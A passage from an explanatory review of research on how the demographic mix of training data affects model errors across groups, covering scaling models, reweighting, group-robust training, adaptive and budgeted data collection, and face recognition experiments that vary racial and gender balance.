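If s² is again 50 and the shared term is zero, the small group's 3% floor remains, and the equal plan also gives errors of 4% for the small group and 1% for the large group. Allocation can close this gap only by cutting the large group to about 1,400 examples, which gives both groups an error of about 3.6%. The gap closes mainly because the large group's error rises from 1% to about 3.6%, while the small group's falls only from 4% to about 3.6%.

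### Tests on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the model on five datasets, dividing each into two groups. In three, the groups were people: patients older and younger than 55 in photographs of skin lesions, online students with more and less education, and men and women in census records. In the other two, the groups were animals and vehicles in photographs, and history and fantasy books in reviews. For each dataset, they kept the total number of examples constant and trained models at 25 allocations, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. They repeated the process ten times.

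Extreme allocations raised average error the most. In the photographs of animals and vehicles, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In the skin images, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. The other three datasets were less sensitive to allocation, though their best allocations also included some examples from each group. Between the extremes, average error hardly changed, while the errors of individual groups often changed considerably. A team can therefore often give the worse-served group a larger share of the training data with little effect on average error.

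The fitted terms differed greatly between datasets. For the photographs of animals and vehicles, the shared term was close to zero, so each group's error depended on its own examples. The fitted p for animals was 0.47, so ten times as many pictures would shrink the group's own term by about two-thirds. The shared term mattered more for the census records, where the fitted p for women was 0.018 and ten times as many women would shrink the group's own term by only 4%.

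These estimates are uncertain because very different values can fit the same results almost equally well. For book reviews, the fit gave history books a high floor and fantasy books a floor of zero, but the first term for fantasy barely shrinks, so it looks like a floor over any realistic range of sample sizes. The standard deviation of the fantasy floor was 0.72, larger than the floor for history books. A team could not tell from this fit whether more fantasy reviews would eventually remove the error. The exponents also differed between groups, contrary to the assumption behind the allocation formula. When Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of book reviews to recommend an allocation for a much larger set, the recommendations varied widely.

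Later work has had the same difficulty. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried such curves on medical images and online comments, but small changes in the data altered the fits substantially, so they used straight lines instead. In their experiments, some groups did not benefit from a larger share of the training data. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to how little a pre-trained model's internal representations separate the groups.

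The finding that error changes little across the middle range of group proportions seems more dependable than any particular optimum. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixes of each of four datasets. Each dataset had four groups, defined by a label and another attribute, such as water birds photographed on land. Many unbalanced mixes did as well as the balanced one. On the bird pictures, the balanced mix averaged 95.3% accuracy, with each group weighted equally, and the best tenth of the mixes scored between 95.9% and 96.6%. Each mix had only one training run, and the best of 343 runs will look good partly by luck. When Pan and colleagues repeated the top mixes three times, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%. The results are therefore better evidence that imbalance can be harmless than that it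 improves accuracy.

Rolf and colleagues needed 1,240 training runs per dataset to fit the scaling model. Pan and colleagues avoid most of that work by estimating how easily a model can distinguish each attribute and calculating which change in the mix should raise accuracy fastest. In their tests, this usually improved accuracy faster than moving directly towards balance. But they chose starting mixes where the two approaches disagreed and their theory predicted a large difference, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. They also warn that people could misuse the finding to justify neglecting vulnerable groups.

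### Reweighting and training on the worst-off group

Reweighting adds no new examples, so it leaves n_g unchanged in the scaling model. It also raises the variance of the result.

In the earlier case, a group makes up 10% of the population but supplies only 200 of 10,000 examples. If errors vary equally from person to person in both groups, weighting each of the 200 by five makes the variance of the average error about a third higher than in a proportional sample of the same size. If the group supplies only 20 examples, each needs a weight of 50, and the variance is almost six times as high as in the proportional sample.

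Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that each group's weight should be inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its errors. Otherwise, an allocation with more examples from the groups whose weights were too high can estimate the same weighted average more precisely. When errors vary equally in every group, the best plan is to collect data in the desired proportions and use no weights. The proof concerns estimating the error of a fixed model, which is only one part of training a good one. In the experiments, reweighting had little effect on the course and census models and made the book-rating model worse.

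Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss (the numerical penalty for wrong predictions) of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss that ordinary training minimises. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give each group a weight and raise the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds. Reweighting by group size fixes the weights in advance, so a small group keeps a high weight even if the model predicts it well.

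The robust method usually failed at first on large neural networks. These networks can memorise their training examples, and once every group's training loss is close to zero, the method has little left to improve. Reweighting has the same problem, because a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by five. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and the robust method both classified the training pictures almost perfectly, but both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new pictures.

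Sagawa and colleagues next made memorising harder by penalising large weights or by stopping the training early. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose to 86.7% for the robust method and fell to 37.8% for ordinary training. They then compared three methods, tuning the penalty and the stopping point for each.

| Dataset | Smallest group | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighting (%) | Robust method (%) |
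|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity photographs | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Pairs of sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The percentages are worst-group accuracies. In the sentence task, which asks whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, reweighting did worse than ordinary training because it gave too much weight to the rare group and too little to the others. The robust method reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. For simple models whose loss is convex (has a single valley), some set of fixed weights would give the same result as the robust method. Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights may not exist for neural networks.

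These gains are large, but in all three datasets the smallest group consists of examples that break a misleading pattern, such as water birds photographed on land or blond men. The pictures already contain the information a model needs to ignore the background, and the training method makes better use of it. The method is less likely to help a group whose own pattern is barely present in the data.

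Rolf and colleagues ran the robust method on their two image datasets, where it reduced group errors more than reweighting did. Both methods helped less as the allocation approached the best one, so part of their value seems to come from compensating for a poor sample. Like adaptive sampling, the robust method can also keep concentrating on a group whose errors come from noise, even though this can't reduce those errors.

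### When minority examples help the majority

In the worked example, each training example moved to the small group reduced the large group's accuracy. Chari, Ba and colleagues (2022) argue in *MIME* that the large group can sometimes gain accuracy instead. Their "majority" is the group for which the task is easier, whatever its size. In their census data, that group is women, who make up a third of the records.

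Examples close to the boundary between two classes are the most useful for teaching a model where to draw it, and a harder group has more of them because its classes overlap more. Once a model has learned from many easy examples and its boundary is nearly right, one example from the harder group may improve it more than another easy one, even for the easier group. The proof assumes that the two groups' ideal boundaries are close together and that the examples within each class are not too spread out. It covers a single added example and a simple classifier, such as the final layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed.

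Chari and colleagues tested the idea on faces, pets, chest X-rays and census records, replacing majority examples with minority ones while keeping the total fixed. Across five experiments, the majority's accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, and 23 of 27 trials showed a gain. In a sixth experiment, models learned to tell males from females, with chickens as the majority and human faces as the minority. The ideal boundaries for the two groups were far apart, and adding human faces reduced accuracy for chickens, as the theory predicts.

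The count of 23 trials out of 27 is weak evidence, because a trial counted as a gain if any of the mixes with minority examples beat the one without them. If five of those mixes were exactly as good as the one without, random variation alone would put at least one of them ahead in about 83% of trials, close to the observed 85%. The researchers also recorded the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which leaves more room for luck. The averages over repeated trials are more persuasive, since they also peaked at a mix with some minority examples, although the X-ray results were erratic. The experiments make it plausible that a modest minority share does not reduce accuracy for the majority, but a gain of one or two points is less certain.

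### What the models assume

The scaling model assumes that every person belongs to exactly one known group. People belong to several, and the intersections of these groups have fewer examples from which to estimate a curve. If some demographic labels are wrong, n_g is also wrong.

It also assumes that labels are equally informative for every group, so following it may mean collecting more of a group's faulty labels. Rolf and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an optimal allocation far above a group's population share may be a sign that the group needs a better model or better measurements.

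The model assumes that each example is a fresh random draw from its group, so n_g does not measure how varied the examples are. The formula also leaves out cost, and examples from a scarce group are often the most expensive to find.

In the scaling model, adding data never increases a group's error, because every term either shrinks or stays the same. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a larger version of their skin-image collection. One source study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images (44%), and all of its images were benign. On test images from the other studies, a model trained on everything rated a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one 89.0% of the time. Leaving that study out of the training data raised the figure to 90.5%.

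## Simulated data collection: methods for choosing which examples to label

Teams can rarely afford to collect the same dataset several times to compare ways of choosing training data, so researchers simulate collection on existing data. They give each method a small part of a dataset, hide the rest (or only its labels), and reveal examples as the method selects them. When the budget runs out, they test the resulting model on examples they set aside at the start.

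Collecting data from the hidden pool is much easier than collecting it in the real world, because somebody has already found the people, persuaded them to take part and cleaned up their records. A simulation can supply 500 more older patients at once, whereas a real hospital might take months to find 80. The pool and the test examples also usually come from the same source, so a simulation seldom shows what happens when the new data come from a different clinic or camera. These studies are good evidence about which method does better under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence about how much a real project would gain.

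### Forecasting from a pilot sample

One method is to collect a small pilot sample, estimate how quickly each group's error falls as its data grow, and divide the remaining budget accordingly. Rolf and colleagues tried this with their scaling model on Goodreads book reviews. Each pilot contained 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books. From the fitted curves they calculated the allocation that minimized the higher of the two genres' forecast losses, then drew a new training set of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 reviews in those proportions. They repeated the process ten times.

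On average, the recommended allocation gave a lower worst-group loss than equal or proportional sampling at all four sizes, without raising the overall loss. But the recommendations from individual pilots could differ widely. For a set of 5,000 reviews, the share recommended for one of the genres ranged from 0.0002 to 0.04 across the ten pilots, so nearly all the reviews would come from the other genre in every case. For 40,000 reviews, the share ranged from 0.00002, which is less than one review, to 0.82.

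The fitted curves for book reviews are nearly flat, which probably explains much of this. The best allocation for the worse-served group usually lies where the two groups' forecasts cross, and a small error in a flat curve moves that crossing a long way. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the forecast as one signal among many, particularly when the planned dataset is much larger than the pilot. A team with a single pilot could refit the curves on random parts of it and check whether the recommendation changes.

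### Sampling from the worst-served group

Adaptive sampling needs no long-range forecast, because the collector measures the model again after each addition. In the method of Abernethy and colleagues, one round goes as follows:

1. Run the current model on a comparison set, which contains labelled examples from every group and stays out of training.
2. Calculate the average loss for each group.
3. Choose the group with the highest loss. In a fixed fraction of rounds, choose the whole population instead, so that one very hard group cannot absorb the entire budget.
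4. Draw a new example at random from the chosen group and obtain its label.
5. Adjust the model's parameters by one small step that reduces the loss on that example.

After the last round, the method averages the parameters from all the rounds to give the final model.

For models with a convex loss, Abernethy and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches the lowest achievable value, with two sources of remaining error. The first shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The second comes from the comparison set and depends mainly on the group with the fewest examples there, so extra rounds do not reduce it. This is a problem for scarce groups, because the model cannot train on examples reserved for comparison.

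The largest test by Abernethy and colleagues used 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes. The model predicted whether a patient would be readmitted, and the groups were five age bands. Sampling 32 records per round from the band for which the model performed worst reduced errors for the two oldest bands compared with ordinary training. But the records were split equally into training, comparison and test sets, so the comparison set held about 34,000 records. Few teams that lack data for a group could set aside nearly that many.

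On two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell while the other groups' losses typically rose. Those tests used the same records for training and evaluation, so they show that the procedure reaches its goal on those records but don't measure how well the model would do on new people.

*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* compared its own selection rule with an earlier version of the one discussed here and found similar results once both had enough tuning. Researchers can tune a rule repeatedly in a simulation because they can put the examples back and start again, but someone collecting real data can't do that after spending the budget.

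### Spending a fixed budget

The group with the highest error is not always the group that would gain most from another example. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, make this objection and propose choosing a dataset the way one would plan any other spending. The builder has a budget B, a cost c_k for each example from group k, and a weight a_k for how much that group's performance matters. If M_k is the performance that group k gets from a given dataset, the task is to

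maximise the sum of a_k × M_k, while keeping the sum of c_k × n_k within B,

where n_k is the number of examples bought from group k.

Their example is a hypothetical model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and a labelled image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. Performance in a country is the square root of its effective number of images, which counts the country's own images in full and images from any other country at 30%. In country 2, its own images count only half.

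| Plan | Images bought in countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Performance in each country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Proportional to land area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7, 16.7, 19.7, 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Always the worst-served country | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |

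Worst-group sampling spends almost half the budget in country 2, where each image improves the model least. The plan with the highest average buys no images there, but the model still does better on country 2 than under equal sampling. This is because the budget pays for 1,000 images instead of 800, and some of the improvement from other countries' images carries over to country 2.

Country 3's performance falls from 19.5 under equal sampling to 17.3 under this plan, purely because its images are expensive. At the normal price, the plan would have treated it like countries 1 and 4. By the same formulas, the plan would buy images in country 3 only if performance there counted more than four times as much as in each other country. Groups that are scarce in existing data are often costly to reach, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. A builder who cares most about the worst-served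 country should still prefer worst-group sampling here, since its lowest score is 18.8, compared with 17.3 under this plan.

Cai and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that does not require the builder to know the learning curves in advance. It spends the budget in small steps, each time on the group with the largest estimated gain in the weighted total. They prove that it finds the best plan if returns diminish and if one group's data do not affect the value of another's, as when each group has its own model. It also came close to the best plan in random test problems where the second condition did not hold.

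They then simulated the genomes of people of European and African descent and trained a separate model for each group to predict a disease. The simulation started with 500 pairs from each group, each with one person who had the disease and one who did not, and had a limit of 5,000 pairs in total. They measured performance as the average benefit per person from treating those the model rated high-risk. It rose from 1.69 to 2.31 for the African group as its data grew from 500 to 5,000 pairs, and from 0.16 to 0.45 for the European group. Worst-group sampling therefore always chose the European group, even after more examples had almost stopped improving its performance. The greedy algorithm, with weights set to each group's population share, gave more data to the African group than proportional sampling did and achieved a higher overall benefit.

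Real genetic scores usually work worse for people of African descent. Cai and colleagues chose the simulated disease's genetic causes in a way that reversed this pattern, and they say the reversal does not represent a general trend. The example shows that worst-group sampling can waste a budget, but not how often it does. The greedy algorithm must estimate the slope of each learning curve from a few noisy measurements, and these estimates are worst for groups with little data.

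### Scoring individual examples

All these methods choose a group and then take any example from it. *Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each candidate by its likely effect on the model. This method needs demographic labels only for a small validation set, which is useful where privacy rules make it hard to record everyone's group.

Training on an example moves the model's parameters in a particular direction, given by the gradient of the loss. Pang and colleagues compare this with the direction that would reduce a measure of unfairness on the validation set:

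estimated change in unfairness ≈ −(step size) × (candidate's gradient · validation set's fairness gradient)

The dot in the middle is the dot product, which is positive when two directions are broadly similar. A candidate with a negative result should make the model fairer. A second score estimates the change in validation loss in the same way.

The calculation requires a label, which the candidates don't yet have, so the method first guesses one for each. It keeps the candidates whose two scores both look favourable and obtains true labels for those with the best fairness scores. It then recalculates the scores, drops any example that no longer looks helpful, and trains on the rest. If validation accuracy falls too far, it rejects the updated model.

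Pang and colleagues report good results on celebrity photographs, census records and criminal-justice records. In a real project, the collector would already have paid for the labels of the dropped examples. Dropping examples because of their labels also makes the training set less like the population, so the result depends heavily on whether the small validation set is typical. If the validation set contains only 20 people from some group, their peculiarities will influence which examples are kept across the whole collection.

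The same kind of calculation can find examples to delete. Zewe's *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* describes D3M, an MIT method that starts from a trained model's mistakes on a minority group. A tracing technique called TRAK estimates which training examples contributed most to each mistake. The researchers combine these estimates across the mistakes, remove the examples that contributed most overall, and retrain the model on the rest.

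Balancing a dataset by deletion usually means discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which removes a lot of useful data. In one test, the MIT method improved worst-group accuracy while removing about 20,000 fewer examples than balancing did. It also outperformed several other techniques across three datasets. Deletion requires no fieldwork and suits cases like the skin-image collection, where data from one source study made the model worse for patients from the others. However, it cannot add information that the dataset lacks, such as more examples of a group that appears in only ten photographs.

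### Data that do not link group to outcome

*FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) uses a different idea of fairness, seeking data from which a model will not learn to connect a person's group with the outcome it predicts. In insurance, for example, skin colour does not cause risk, but social inequality can make the two correlate in the records. The paper calls a dataset fair if it could have come from a world without that connection, where knowing a person's group would not help predict the outcome once the other relevant facts were known.

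FairBED extends Bayesian experimental design, a family of methods that select whichever observations should reduce uncertainty the most. It scores a plan for collecting data as

expected information about the outcome − β × penalty,

where β sets how much fairness counts. The penalty can measure how strongly the data couple group and outcome, how much they reveal about group membership, or the sum of the two. A penalty alone would be useless as a goal, because collecting nothing would satisfy it perfectly.

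In one test, the methods chose 400 census records to label, and a model trained on them predicted who earned more than $50,000. Half the people did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The "effect of sex" in the table is the average change in the predicted probability when only the recorded sex changes. The "parity gap" is the difference between the average predictions for men and women.

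| How the method chose records | Accuracy (%) | Effect of sex (points) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9 | 5.9 | 24.4 |
| Where the model was least certain | 84.1 | 8.6 | 18.1 |
| FairBED, coupling penalty, β = 1 | 80.1 | 4.2 | 23.0 |
| FairBED, coupling penalty, β = 10 | 74.1 | 3.3 | 17.1 |
| FairBED, both penalties, β = 10 | 66.6 | 2.5 | 11.6 |

FairBED's strongest setting more than halves the effect of sex but lowers accuracy by 16 points. Some of the reduction in the effect of sex occurs because the model learns less about everything. To account for this, Hedman and colleagues compared FairBED with random samples small enough to give the same accuracy, and the effect of sex was still up to 26% lower with FairBED. On the parity gap, which FairBED does not aim to reduce, ordinary uncertainty sampling did about as well as the coupling penalty at β = 10 and was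 10 points more accurate.

This simulation is more realistic than most in that it reveals a person's group only along with the label, as a survey would. Many earlier methods assume that the collector knows everyone's group beforehand. But the table does not report the model's accuracy for each group, which is the usual concern with representation bias. The approach also depends on judging that the link between group and outcome is illegitimate. For a marker like HbA1c, which behaves differently across ethnicities, using a model that ignores the link could lead to worse treatment for patients.

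### When representative data gave less fair classifiers

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, found that more representative training sets rarely made classifiers fairer and often made them less fair. They measured fairness mainly by the gap in AUC between two groups. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The gap can widen even when AUC rises for both groups, so the finding does not by itself mean that representative data harmed the worse-served group.

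In one experiment, Borza and colleagues assembled training sets of 2,000 patients from 48,612 intensive care records, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. When they picked patients directly from the whole collection, raising a group's share either improved that group's AUC or left it unchanged. Some mixes closed the gap between age groups, but one ethnic group and one sex had a higher AUC at every share.

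They also built the sets hospital by hospital, choosing a site in each round and taking a random sample of its patients. This time, raising a group's share above its share of the test set lowered AUC for every group, both for ethnicity and for sex. A very high share may require drawing on the few hospitals with enough patients from that group, which would narrow the range of hospitals in the training set. Real collectors usually have to work through sites, so a demographic target could reduce other kinds of variety in their data.

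Borza and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a sample that matches the population need not equalise errors between groups. In a simple case with one predictive feature, two groups have equal expected error only if their numbers of examples are proportional to the squares of their noise levels, so a group with three times the noise needs nine times the examples. The calculation counts only the error from misplacing the decision threshold. Chen and colleagues showed that noise also causes some error that no ratio of examples can remove.

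On census records, a group's share made little difference except near 0% and 100%. A more complex model narrowed the gap between men and women and, up to a point, improved overall accuracy. This looks like what Chen and colleagues call a difference in statistical bias.

The same paper describes a case where representation did matter. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with participants who were nearly all white, and its formula for heart disease risk was inaccurate for other groups. Later researchers kept the same risk factors but re-estimated their weights from racially diverse cohorts, and the formula then predicted about equally well across racial groups.

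### Imitating a company's response to an audit

A company whose product fails an audit will probably keep its old data, buy some more and retrain once or twice. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern simulated this for face recognition in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition* (2023). They trained a model on people from only one racial group, then added people in batches, either from the same group or from another. A run might start with 200 African American people and add 50 East Asian people at a time. They repeated this for three face datasets and three types of model.

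Each batch enlarges the training set, so the useful comparison is between equal-sized additions from different groups. Adding people from the group with the lowest initial accuracy helped that group most and narrowed the gaps between groups. Adding people from the best-served group widened the gaps, even when that group had been missing from the original training set. This is a good reason not to choose a group merely because it is absent.

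Hong and colleagues found that adding data from any group improved accuracy for every group tested, with no sign that helping one group harmed another. Their design only added data, which makes such harm less likely. These main findings held for all the datasets and models, but other findings did not. In one dataset, for example, training on a single racial group worked well for all racial groups.

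The setting exaggerates the gains a company should expect. Adding the first 50 people from a group probably improves a model more than adding 50 to several thousand, and commercial training sets seldom leave a group out entirely. One of the three datasets also had only 20 test subjects per group, and another had only 24. The third had 3,000, but its creators assigned race partly from nationality and partly with Face++, one of the companies whose software *Gender Shades* had audited.

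## Face recognition experiments that change the racial and gender mix

Hong and colleagues only added people to their training sets. Other researchers have kept a face dataset the same size and varied its mix of men and women, or of racial groups, which tests more directly whether balanced data produce equal accuracy across groups. Leaving a group out of the training data greatly reduces accuracy for that group. But a balanced training set usually still leaves a gap in accuracy between groups, and researchers disagree about the cause.

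### How face verification works

Face verification compares two photographs, as in the NIST tests. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and the software calculates a similarity score from the two lists. It declares a match if the score is above a threshold, so the threshold sets the balance between false matches and missed matches (false non-matches).

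The same threshold can produce different false match rates in different groups. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested a leading recogniser on three sets of photographs taken under controlled conditions. The threshold that produced one false match in 100,000 comparisons of men produced about one in 10,000 comparisons of women.

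### Varying the share of women

In 2020 many researchers suspected that recognisers did worse on women because training sets contained fewer women than men. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, using two public collections of web photographs, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. They made seven training sets from each: the full collection, which had more men than women, a balanced version with the surplus men removed, and five smaller sets of equal size in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the people. They trained the same network on every set with each of three loss functions, which produced 42 models. They tested the models on high-quality portraits, celebrity pictures of widely varying quality, and police-style photographs, analysed separately for white people and African Americans.

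Balanced training did not equalise accuracy between men and women. Models trained on the larger balanced sets were more accurate for men than for women in 22 of 24 comparisons. The next table shows accuracy on the photographs of white people for models trained on the five equal-sized sets from MS1MV2 with the best loss function. Accuracy here is the percentage of same-person pairs that the model accepts when the threshold allows one false match in 100,000.

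| Women in the training set | Accuracy for men (%) | Accuracy for women (%) | Average (%) | Men's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 97.22 | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 97.86 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 98.35 | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 98.08 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.31 | −6.80 |

The balanced set gave the best average. The 75% female set gave the smallest gap in all four tests with this collection and loss function. Across all the collections and loss functions, a mostly or entirely female set had the smallest gap in 18 of 23 comparisons, leaving out one combination that recognised almost nobody. The paper's tables and conclusions contradict its abstract, which states that a set with more men minimises the gap.

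The gap between men and women in the table narrows mostly because accuracy falls for men. Between the 50% and 75% sets, accuracy rose by 0.12 points for women and fell by 0.65 for men. The same change had a better result on the African American photographs, where women gained 0.41 points and men lost 0.29. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Accuracy for women also benefited from photographs of men in the training data. Training only on women gave the best accuracy for women in 6 of 24 comparisons, while training only on men gave the best accuracy for men in 20. When Albiero and colleagues used the best loss function, removing photographs of men to balance the full MS1MV2 collection lowered women's accuracy on the photographs of white people from 99.39% to 99.09%. With the simplest loss function, the same removal raised women's accuracy from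 83.07% to 88.42%, so a result from a weak recogniser may not hold for a strong one.

### 89 racial mixes

Most experiments on race use two datasets. The training set, BUPT-BalancedFace, has about 1.3 million pictures of 28,000 people, with 7,000 people under each of four labels: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each label. Half the pairs show one person and half show two, so guessing would score 50%. The people pictured did not choose these labels themselves, which causes further problems.

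Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, drew 89 training sets from BUPT-BalancedFace, each with a different racial mix. Every set had 5,000 people and 18 pictures of each. They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. Six of the mixes gave these results:

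| People labelled African / Asian / Caucasian / Indian | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 / 1,250 / 1,250 / 1,250 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 1,500 / 1,167 / 1,167 / 1,166 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
| 1,417 / 1,250 / 1,167 / 1,166 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 11.9 |
| 1,167 / 1,167 / 1,500 / 1,166 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 11.4 |
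| 2,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 2,000 / 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 16.5 |

Gwilliam and colleagues present the second row as evidence that a slightly skewed set can be fairer than a balanced one. The third row makes this doubtful, because swapping just 83 people raised the variance from 8.2 to 11.9. Of the 22 mixes closest to balance, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced one, including the mix with extra Caucasian faces. Since almost any small change from balance seems to lower the variance, the balanced run's variance was probably high by chance.

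The larger skews provide better evidence. Raising the African share to 40% improved accuracy for African faces by almost three points and hardly changed it for the other groups, although each lost 250 people. Raising the Caucasian share to 40% increased the variance.

Gwilliam and colleagues also report that training only on faces labelled African produced less bias than balanced training. In a separate experiment, repeated five times with larger sets of 7,000 people, a model trained only on African faces scored 85.5% on African pairs, 75.0% on Asian, 82.4% on Caucasian and 80.9% on Indian. The variance of those scores, about 14.6, is much lower than for models trained on any other single group (24 to 42) but slightly higher than the 13.5 for the balanced mix in the smaller experiment. The advantage over balanced training therefore looks fragile, although the difference in size makes this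 comparison rough.

Variance is also an odd target, because it does not show whether leaving a group out of training made the model less accurate on that group. The lowest of the 89 variances came from a training set that was 25% African and 75% Asian, with no Caucasian or Indian faces. The training sets were also small, at 90,000 pictures each. The balanced model got a quarter of the test pairs wrong, while models trained on all of BUPT-BalancedFace get about one in twenty wrong, and the best mix for those models could be different.

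### The case for balance

FairFace is a collection of face photographs that Karkkainen and Joo balanced by race, gender and age. According to *D3G* (2025), they showed that this balance helped a classifier label those three attributes more accurately, even on new datasets with more non-white faces. Because the task was classification, as in *Gender Shades*, the result is only indirect evidence about verification.

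More direct evidence comes from experiments that leave groups out. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, trained one model on all of BUPT-BalancedFace and four others, each on the same data minus one group, then tested all five on RFW.

| Training set | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.9 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| Without African faces | 80.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 93.2 |
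| Without Asian faces | 92.3 | 84.0 | 95.2 | 93.3 |
| Without Caucasian faces | 91.9 | 92.8 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Without Indian faces | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

When African faces were left out of training, the error rate for African pairs nearly tripled, from 7.1% to 19.8%. The smaller training set can't explain much of this, because accuracy for each of the other groups fell by less than a percentage point. Leaving out Caucasian faces was the only change that narrowed the spread between groups, and it did so by lowering accuracy for all four.

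These results address a different question from the 89 mixes and are much clearer. They show that a group needs to be present in reasonable numbers, but not that 25% is better than 20% or 30%. This agrees with Rolf and colleagues' finding that allocation matters most at the extremes.

### What remains after balancing

The model trained on all four groups still had an error rate of 7.1% for African pairs and 4.3% for Caucasian pairs. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on the same dataset and found a slightly larger gap, with error rates of 6.6% for African pairs and 3.3% for Caucasian pairs.

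Even these figures may make the models look better than they would in use. Studies that use RFW usually calculate accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, whereas a real system normally has one threshold for everybody. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a single threshold and measured how unequally the errors were distributed across groups. Its measure is a version of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors.

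One study trained the same network separately on BUPT-BalancedFace and on BUPT-GlobalFace, a larger collection of 2 million pictures of 38,000 people whose racial mix roughly follows the world's population. It tested both models on RFW and on a second balanced test set, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW).

| Test set | Training set | Same-person pairs accepted (%) | Inequality of false matches | Inequality of missed matches |
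|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | Balanced | 74.1 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| RFW | Larger, unbalanced | 78.5 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| BFW | Balanced | 76.6 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BFW | Larger, unbalanced | 74.9 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Training on the unbalanced set spread missed matches more evenly across groups on both tests, but it made false matches on BFW almost twice as unequal. The two training sets differ in size as well as mix, so the experiment cannot separate those effects. The RFW figures for false matches are also very imprecise, because they seem to rest on very few errors. The values reported for different methods differ in equal steps, consistent with a total of about 11 false matches across all four groups, so one more could noticeably change the result.

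With balanced training, switching to a larger network raised average accuracy on RFW and reduced the spread between the groups' accuracies. But the inequality of false matches at a single threshold rose from 0.64 to 0.88 on RFW and from 0.44 to 0.64 on BFW. Whether the larger network appears fairer therefore depends on the measure used.

The most recent case for balance, *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026), uses about 500,000 generated pictures of 10,000 imaginary people, with uniform proportions of age, race and gender labels. A recogniser trained on these pictures had an accuracy gap of 0.043 on BFW, compared with 0.068 and 0.087 for recognisers trained on two other synthetic sets, but its overall accuracy on standard tests was lower. The result is encouraging, but it is not a controlled test of balance, because the recogniser with the largest gap also used a smaller network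 and fewer pictures (about 300,000).

### Hair and makeup

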